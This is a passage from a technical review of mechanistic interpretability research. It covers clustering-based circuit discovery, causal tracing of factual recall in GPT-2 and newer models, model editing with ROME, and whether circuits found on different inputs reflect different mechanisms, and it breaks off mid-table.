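Rai and colleagues propose to group the examples first and then extract a circuit from each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every example with EAP-IG. Each example now has a list of scores, with about 32,000 entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Marked edges get a 1 and the others a 0.
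3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Divide the examples into K clusters with k-means, which places each example in the cluster whose average is nearest.
5. Apply ordinary circuit discovery to each cluster separately.

The clustering uses no task or variant labels. As a control, Rai and colleagues divided the examples at random into groups of the same sizes.

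In all three models, when a dataset combined several tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method found four clusters of IOI prompts and three of sequence completion prompts. The circuits for the sequence completion clusters scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did poorly on sequence completion. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks. This is an easy test, though. Prompts from different tasks have few words in common, so clustering them by their text would probably separate them too.

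Separating variants of one task is harder. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all of the IOI examples and 87 to 99% of the binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The clusters' circuits also divided the test prompts by variant clearly in four of these pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups divided them in two pairs, so the advantage is small given only seven pairs. On the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

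Some differences in the text do not show up in the clusters. In both models tested on entity binding, prompts with commas and prompts with full stops were spread evenly over the clusters. But the method also separates prompts whose circuits are interchangeable. In Llama, it perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, although the two circuits work equally well on either kind of sum. It also put questions of the form "How much is 20 plus 40?" in their own cluster, although the circuits for all three phrasings score between 0.96 and 1.03 on one another's prompts. A cluster therefore shows that some examples have similar edge scores, but not necessarily that the model processes them by a different mechanism from the rest. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses.

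### Choosing the number of clusters

For datasets that combine tasks, Rai and colleagues chose K with the gap statistic, which compares the clusters with those found in random data. Let W_K be the total spread within K clusters. Adding clusters makes W_K smaller even if the data have no real groups, so the statistic measures how much smaller it is than in random data:

Gap(K) = average of log W_K over random datasets − log W_K for the real data

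They used 20 random datasets and chose the smallest K for which Gap(K) was at least Gap(K + 1) minus a margin for random variation. They tried values of K from 2 to 20, so the procedure can never find that a dataset has only one group, which is the assumption it was meant to test.

The number of clusters also depended on the clustering method. On the combined tasks in GPT-2 small, three versions gave six or seven clusters and a fourth gave twelve. For datasets with only two or three variants of one task, the gap statistic typically gave ten clusters. Rai and colleagues considered this too many and instead set K, the number of clusters, to the number of variants. The results on variants therefore show how well the method works when the number of groups is already known. Franco and colleagues made a similar choice when they grouped IOI circuits in a tree, because the height at which they cut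 the tree determined the number of groups.

Splitting the dataset further leaves fewer examples for each circuit. If 600 examples form ten equal clusters, each edge score is an average over 60 examples. When the clusters do not correspond to real groups, the standard error of that average is about 3.2 (√10) times as large as before the split. When they do, lower variation within each group can offset the smaller sample. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 1 in one group and 0 in another of equal size, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. The standard deviation over the whole dataset is about 0.54, so splitting the dataset in two reduces the standard error even though it halves the number of examples.

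A good test of a split would be to assign each new example to a cluster from its edge scores, run only that cluster's circuit, and check whether that circuit does better than a single circuit with as many edges as all the clusters' circuits combined. If it does not, the extra clusters probably fit noise. Rai and colleagues used a more lenient check of coverage, which gives each test example the score of whichever circuit suits it best. That score can only rise as circuits are added, so even random groups benefit. They leave the assignment of new examples to future work.

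In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) instead split inputs by which hypothesis about the model's intermediate steps fits them. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and listed several hypotheses, such as that the model adds the first two numbers before the third. They tested each hypothesis by patching the activations thought to hold the intermediate result and checking whether the output changed as predicted. They then assigned as many inputs as possible to each hypothesis while keeping its accuracy above a threshold. The remaining inputs went to a trivial hypothesis that is always right because it includes no intermediate steps.

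Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial hypothesis. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single hypothesis in the combinations they highlight covered more than half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, but a combination of two covered up to 88%. The gain holds for those inputs, but the method only lists the inputs and doesn't give a rule for sorting them. Without such a rule, the split does not predict how the model will process an input outside the lists, and a larger set of hypotheses could fit the same results without explaining more.

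### Several mechanisms on one example

Grouping examples cannot separate mechanisms that operate on the same example. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found three such mechanisms in entity binding. The positional mechanism retrieves the answer by its place in the list, the lexical mechanism finds the word bound to the one in the question, and the reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer.

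Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by designing pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into a run on the first. The positional mechanism should then give "jam", because Ann comes second in the second prompt and the person who comes second in the first prompt loves jam. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which Ann loves in the first prompt, and the reflexive mechanism should give "pie", the answer to the second prompt.

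In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked words instead of two, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. The mechanisms also strengthened or weakened one another on the same prompt. A causal model that combined all three reached 95% agreement with the language model's predictions. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found that several mechanisms also contribute to a single answer in factual recall.

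These findings do not readily explain the failed transfer between the first and eighth objects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism dominates at both ends of a list, so one would expect similar circuits there. But their lists were longer, and the same mechanism may use different edges for the first item and the last.

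## Causal tracing of factual recall

A well-known claim in interpretability is that a language model recalls facts in the MLP blocks of its middle layers, while it processes the last token of the subject's name. The original evidence was an average over many prompts. Later studies sorted prompts by how the model reached its answer, reworded the questions, repeated the experiment on newer models, and tried to change facts at the layers where tracing found the largest effects.

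### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The facts came from their dataset, CounterFact. Each of its 21,919 records contains a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. They let the model continue each prompt and kept the fact if the model named the right object before any other capitalised word. They then traced all the text before the object, including any words the model had added.

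On these prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%. Noise on the subject's tokens, drawn ten times per prompt, lowered it to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues then restored clean states one at a time and averaged the effects by layer and by type of token, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt. The resulting heat map had two sites with strong effects. The late site, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, was no surprise, because the model produces its answer there. The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was new. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. (Figures in the appendix imply about 6.5.)

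To separate the effects of MLP blocks and attention, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers of one or the other at a time. At the last subject token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. In a further test, they restored a state but held the MLP blocks at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while freezing attention caused no similar loss. They concluded that the middle MLP blocks recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

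### Facts that do not fit the average

The location of the strongest effect varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best run of ten MLP blocks separately for each prompt, the right answer's probability rose to 23.6% on average, about 82% of the way back to its original value. When the position that was best on average was used for every prompt, the probability reached only 15.0%, about 35% of the way back. Some of this gap is a statistical artefact, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

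Some facts break the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. For the maker of Windows Media Player it is "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is "Madame". In another case, no part of the subject's name is decisive, and the model seems to use the word "performing" in the prompt to predict that a musician plays the piano. In the averaged map, these exceptions only lower the main peak slightly.

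The model may have answered the last two questions correctly without recalling anything about the subject. "Madame" suggests France whoever the woman is, and "performing" suggests an instrument whoever the musician is. Testing only facts that the model gets right does not exclude such cases.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested whether the tracing result depends on how the model reaches its answer. They built four sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Three of the sets cover seven relations, such as birthplace and citizenship, with at least five wordings of each. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings. The table shows the sets for GPT-2 XL.

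| Set | How the prompts were chosen | Example and the model's answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject; confident and correct answer; no sign of a heuristic | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | 1,322 |
| Heuristics | Invented subject; confident answer; signs of one heuristic | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | Obscure subject; answer in the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia | 3,282 |
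| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | 1,000 |

Saynova and colleagues looked for three heuristics, in which the answer repeats part of the subject's name, fits the kind of name a person has, or follows from the rest of the prompt. They tested for the third by replacing the name with a word such as "He" or "It" and checking whether the model still favoured the same answer. They used Wikipedia page views to decide which subjects were well known.

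They traced 1,000 prompts from each set and divided each restored probability by the probability that the noise had removed, so that confident answers would not dominate the average. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic language modelling, the decisive states were in late layers at the end of the prompt. Heuristics produced no decisive position. The results for the Llama models led to the same conclusions.

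Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The average again peaked at the early site, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets without a clear peak there. For example, if restoring the early site recovered 40% of the lost probability for exact recall and 5% for the other prompts, the average would be about 17%, which could still stand out on a heat map. Without the division, exact recall dominated the average even more.

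These results support the original claim for facts that the model really recalls, but not for every correct answer. The comparison is imperfect because the sets differ in more than how the model finds its answer: the exact-recall subjects are well known, while the heuristic subjects do not exist. Confidence also matters, since less probable answers showed larger effects at the end of the prompt. If the answer follows from the rest of the prompt, noise on the subject barely lowers the answer's probability, so restoring any state can recover little.

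Saynova and colleagues also examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. They found signs of a heuristic in 510 of them (42%). Another 478 (40%) had a well-known subject and no such signs. Both figures are rough. The test for names, which flagged 175 of the 205 facts to which it applied, prompts the model to say where a name is common. If the model has stored where a famous person comes from, it may well answer with that country, so some of the flagged facts could be real recall. Some of the 478 could also be guesses, which Saynova and colleagues could not detect in these data.

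The method of selecting facts also let in some faulty prompts. Some gave away the answer because they included words the model had added, such as a prompt about an athlete who plays "the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey". Eight prompts contained the word "not", so the answer counted as correct made the sentence false. For 22 facts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more probable.

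An average over unsorted correct answers therefore supports the claim that the early site matters for a good share of them, but not that it matters for any particular one. The differences between the sets are detectable from single prompts. A small neural network given only a prompt's tracing effects identified the prompt's set 73 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The network may have relied partly on differences in confidence.

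### Rewording a question about one fact

If a model stores a fact in one place, different questions about that fact should lead to the same components. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this for knowledge neurons, the MLP neurons with the highest gradient-based scores for the right answer. They used 27,610 facts covering 36 relations and found the neurons separately for each wording of a fact. Their consistency score is

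CS = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose three wordings give four neurons each, and one neuron appears in two of the lists. The lists then contain 11 distinct neurons, so the score is 1/11, or about 0.09. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They used three scoring methods and counted the facts that were inconsistent under all of them.

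They also set the weights of one wording's neurons to zero and measured whether this erased the answer to the other wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Inconsistent facts | Erasure carries over, inconsistent facts | Erasure carries over, consistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The threshold is lenient, since even the facts above it had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.25, so most of their neurons were specific to one wording as well. But the three scoring methods are all variants of integrated gradients and may share the same errors. The erasure test is better evidence because it measures what the neurons do. In LLaMA3-8b, the effect of erasing the neurons of every wording did carry over for inconsistent facts (0.40), but the erasure also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how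 poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the idea that a fact has a fixed location with what they call query localisation, in which knowledge neurons belong to a particular question rather than to the fact, and attention selects which of them become active. To support the claim about attention, they weakened the strongest attention scores for a question. The activity of that question's neurons fell sharply, while the activity of neurons for other wordings and of randomly chosen neurons changed little.

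Their own editing method is evidence against the strongest version of the first part. It selects neurons whose scores are high on average and vary little between wordings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing these neurons carried over to other wordings at 0.30 and raised perplexity by only 9%. So even an inconsistent fact probably uses some of the same neurons across wordings, along with others that depend on the question.

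It is also doubtful whether knowledge neurons store facts at all. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the original scoring method to one layer of a model and found eight neurons that ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts, although the prompts were about different things. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. With only 20 prompts this is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a neuron can influence an answer without storing it. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) recommends using learned features instead of neurons, and reports that edits to features carry over better to reworded questions.

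Rewording can also shift the result of causal tracing itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) traced three sentences in GPT-2 XL that all lead from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and the traced layers were 16, 12 and 20. Two sentences about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. A broad peak can move by several layers without much change in the rest of the curve, and these are only five prompts, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

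### Newer models

Researchers have found the two sites in many other models. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers had a more visible role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and found both sites in every language model it tested, but found only the late site active in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model.

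Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models on 100 correctly answered facts each. The early effects were in MLP blocks in the GPT and LLaMA models, but in the attention of the first layers in the Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen. Some models may have guessed more of their correct answers than others, but that would not easily explain this difference, since guesses strengthen the late site rather than early attention.

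However, a second test did not confirm the result for Qwen. When Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept early attention at its noisy values, the effect hardly fell. They attributed this to the test and tried another. This time they zeroed the output of five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. By this measure, attention contributed more than MLP blocks. But producing words related to a subject differs from recalling a particular fact about it, so the role of early attention in Qwen remains uncertain.

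Two studies found that the peak layer depends on training and on the form of the information. *Moir* (2026) traced three model families before and after instruction tuning. The general shape of the curves stayed the same, but in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J. The peak was in layers 2 to 4 for prompts that gave a rule as a formula or a description, and in layers 13 to 15 for prompts about instances of the rule. The last subject token was the most important in both cases, so the token position seems more stable than the layer.

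### Editing at the traced layer

Meng and colleagues wanted to confirm the early site by changing facts there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the block's internal activity at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. The value v is a vector that, when the block outputs it, makes the model give the new answer. Researchers find v by optimisation and then change the matrix to

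W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and it keeps the change to other memories small. On average, edits at layer 18, within the early site, carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that facts are stored at that site.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the relation also holds for single facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but many facts had their strongest tracing effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

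Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures overstate the contrast, because ROME produced more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance must come from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also measured whether edits carry over to reworded prompts. On that measure, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

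They also tried to make editing more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased facts, strengthened them, changed the answer to the one the model gives under noise, and trained the model to answer correctly despite noise on the subject. They used four editing methods for these tasks. The largest contribution from tracing was 3.2 points, in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. The results were similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and in GPT-2 XL. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work that reached the same conclusion with more models, and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead.

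### Why tracing predicts editing so poorly

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing estimates where information about the answer is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing succeeds wherever a change can override that information, which may be before or after the layers that normally supply it. The ROME formula makes this plausible, because the optimisation searches for an output at the chosen layer that produces the new answer, whether or not that layer stored the old one. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact, in which case edits should work throughout that range.

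An edit described by Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. When the unedited GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", words related to South Africa first appeared among its leading candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 meant to change the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edited model therefore did not seem to recall the new fact the way it had recalled the old one. Tracing would have selected layer 7, and an edit there had similar results.

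*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides further support from models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. Gradient scores and ablation identified the same location as tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing result is unlikely to explain the difference.

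The other explanation is that the traced location of a single fact is unreliable. The sentences about the Eiffel Tower support this, as do the facts whose decisive token is not the last one. Hase and colleagues also selected facts that the model answered correctly, so some of the 652 answers may be guesses with no stored association to find. They also found that when fewer layers were restored together, more facts had their peak near the first or last layer.

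Measurements would have to be very unreliable to remove a strong correlation. Measurement error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same facts. If repeated traces correlated at only 0.25, a true correlation of 0.8 would still appear as 0.4. Hase and colleagues found nothing close to 0.4, and zeroing activations instead of restoring them gave the same result. The limited variation in edit success may hide part of the relation, but overriding explains more of the evidence. Tracing each fact several times, with new noise and new wordings, would show how much unreliability contributes.

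If edits in many places can override a fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference for model behaviour more generally. They adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model.

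## When two different circuits are the same mechanism

Circuits found on different inputs often share few edges, but low overlap alone does not show that the model processes the inputs differently. Researchers judge whether two circuits are the same by at least three standards, and a pair can meet one and fail another.

The simplest standard is edge overlap, under which two circuits are the same if they contain the same edges. The Jaccard overlap measures how similar their edge sets are.

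Transfer compares how well circuits perform. Let C_A and C_B be the circuits found on two kinds of input, A and B. By this standard, they are the same mechanism if C_A performs as well as C_B on inputs of kind B, and C_B performs as well as C_A on inputs of kind A.

Interchange interventions compare the signals inside the model by copying an activation from a run on an input of kind A into a run on an input of kind B. If the model uses that activation in the same way on both kinds of input, the output should change to what the copied information implies. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which this happens.

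Two circuits can carry different signals even when they share edges or transfer succeeds between them. Franco and colleagues showed, for example, that head 9.9 receives opposite signals in the two IOI name orders.

### A model with two routes

Circuits with no edges in common can still pass the tests of transfer and interchange. Suppose a model computes an answer along two routes, P and Q, each two edges long, and runs both on every input, although either would be enough. A pruning algorithm tests P first and then Q, and removes a route if doing so changes the output by less than 0.010.

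On common words, removing P changes the output by 0.009, so the algorithm removes it. Q is now the only route left and has to stay. On rare words, removing P changes the output by 0.011, so P stays. Removing Q then changes the output by 0.009 more on the algorithm's measure, and Q goes. (The measure here is the distance between output distributions, which can be small even when an answer depends on a single route's support; to keep the example simple, suppose P alone is enough.)

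The circuit for common words is Q, the circuit for rare words is P, and they share 0 of 4 edges. Yet each circuit gives the right answer on both kinds of word, and the model did not change between the two searches. A difference of 0.002 in one measurement determined which route the search kept.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in a real model. They found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 by training a mask that switches each edge on or off, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Edges outside the circuit passed on zeros. With either circuit, the model chose the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

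These circuits do not behave like the two routes in the toy model. Removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between two names. Removing the first circuit removes only 96 of the second circuit's edges, so an independent second route should have kept working. Either those 96 edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In the second case, training the mask may have assembled a solution that the intact model does not use.

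Chen and colleagues also report an IOI circuit with only three edges. The mechanism Wang and colleagues described needs at least four consecutive edges, running from the input to a head that detects the repeated name, then to an S-Inhibition head, a Name Mover and the output, so the three-edge circuit probably solves the task in another way. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task. Their results more clearly support the narrower claim that a circuit's success at a task does not show that the intact model performs the task the same way.

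### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.

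Interchange, which swaps values between runs, also failed to single out one explanation. The team wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. A match counted as perfect if the swaps always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

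These counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. A valid circuit does not have to be minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with one spare edge count as two. XOR also has only four input combinations, which makes it easy to reproduce. But the criteria did not determine a single circuit even with the network, task and data fixed. When two datasets produce different circuits, the searches may have ended at different members of a large set of equally good circuits.

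The paper also discusses whether the uniqueness of an explanation matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that works. But a claim about where the network performs a computation is harder to defend if other locations pass the same tests.

### Phantom specialisation

Bayat Makou tested whether circuits in language models that differ between inputs also compute different things. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should copy the target as the next word. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with others.

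In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. The four bands were centred on roughly 2 to 100 occurrences per million in the Pythia models' training text, and each had 703 lowercase words with the same distribution of lengths. The fifth condition, a control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Testing five Pythia models in each condition, with three independently drawn datasets for each combination, gave 75 circuits.

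The search method, ACDC, starts with the full model and removes edges that change the output by less than a threshold when patched. The table gives averages for each model. The last column shows how much of a circuit's accuracy remains when only the edges found in all five conditions are kept.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions | Accuracy kept by common edges |
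|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14% |

The circuits look specialised when compared by their edges. In every model, circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tend to be larger. But most of the disagreement between circuits is already present among circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges recur in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit does about equally well on the test data from the other draws.

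Performance depends much less on the band than these differences in structure suggest. Bayat Makou calls this phantom specialisation because the circuits have different edges but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things. In the models above 70M, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, so edges found in only one or two were hardly needed. The edges common to all five recovered much less, as we would expect if several edges can serve the same function and each search keeps a different selection. In the toy model, the two circuits share no edges.

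A further test added a band's own edges to the common ones. In Pythia-1.4B this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was 81% in Pythia-70M and at least 93% in the other models. Bayat Makou describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model the gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the complete circuit, so the added set was probably everything in the circuit outside the common edges. If so, the test shows that complete circuits transfer to other conditions, and the 99% result is the better evidence about edges specific to one band.

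### How small a difference the tests could detect

The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou attributes it to the replacement values for ablated edges, because it disappeared when those values were zeros. But under zero ablation the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked at all, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models rose to 5 to 7 points, although it varied too much to be significant. A small real effect therefore remains possible.

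The drop in one direction was also larger than the average. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of more common words reached 71.7% on the two bands of rarer words, whereas the rarer words' own circuits averaged about 83%. Transfer from rarer to more common words was nearly perfect, probably because the circuits for rarer words keep more of the model. This is a reason not to rely on a circuit found only on common words, even if the model uses the same mechanism for common and rare words.

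For the interchange test, Bayat Makou copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the models from 160M upwards, the output changed to the copied prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and using two prompts from the same band made almost no difference. These figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models and the third from last in the other two. By then the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the model represents its answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it reached the answer by the same steps.

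A positive control tested whether the procedure would distinguish two mechanisms known to differ. Bayat Makou trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it must answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model.

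In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a difference as large as that between attention and MLP blocks, but the control does not show that the procedure would detect two mechanisms that use the same heads to carry different signals.

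Bayat Makou repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. Edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and only Pythia-410M had a significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer from rarer to more common words was no longer better than transfer the other way. This supports the view that circuit size explains the uneven transfer in the copying task.

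### Keeping whole components or only the chosen edges

A researcher can test a circuit by keeping only its edges, or by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit contains one of them, the first test keeps one and the second keeps all 200.

Bayat Makou compared the two tests on the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges alone gave about 12% accuracy, and keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components raised it by 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. The 85-point increase applies to this reduced set of edges, not to a complete circuit. A complete circuit in Pythia-1.4B already reached 88% with only its own edges.

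Testing a circuit by keeping whole components can restore edges that the circuit leaves out. This can make an incomplete circuit look complete, or make two circuits that differ in those edges look equally good. Such tests can also fail to distinguish tasks, as Li and Subramani found with circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Keeping whole components is a fair way to test whether certain heads are sufficient, but not to test claims about particular connections between them.

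### When high overlap is misleading

Overlap can also be too high. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, listing the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. The lists had an average overlap of 0.666 on proofs that both models solved.

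Many heads had equal scores, however, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that accounted for their scores. Even when the search was repeated on the same sparse model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above a baseline of 0.75 to 0.77.

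The two models may use the same method despite the low figures, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and one model's third head might do what another model's seventh head does. Sheng and Fu tested a difference in structure more directly, by removing the components that two circuits did not share, and found that it corresponded to a difference in function. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components that were absent from the circuits for the single rules. In the sparse model, removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

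They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, what random baseline they used and at what level they compared circuits. Without the tie-breaking rule and the baseline, a reader could not tell whether an overlap of 0.666 meant anything.

### Word frequency and sentence patterns

The findings on word frequency are compatible with the studies that found different circuits for different templates. Changing word frequency leaves the relevant information in the same order and position, so the model can probably use the same method. A new template can move that information, and retrieving it may then require other heads.

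In the copying task, overlap between bands was nearly as high as overlap within them, but the two groups of agreement templates that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small had almost no overlap. This low overlap is closer to the positive control than to phantom specialisation, although the position of the changed word may explain part of it.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for a shared agreement mechanism in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B from sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", then tested its necessity and sufficiency on other patterns. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when averages replace the circuit's activations. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the opposite verb when the circuit receives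 its activations from the sentence with the opposite number.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (original pattern) | 78% | 83% |
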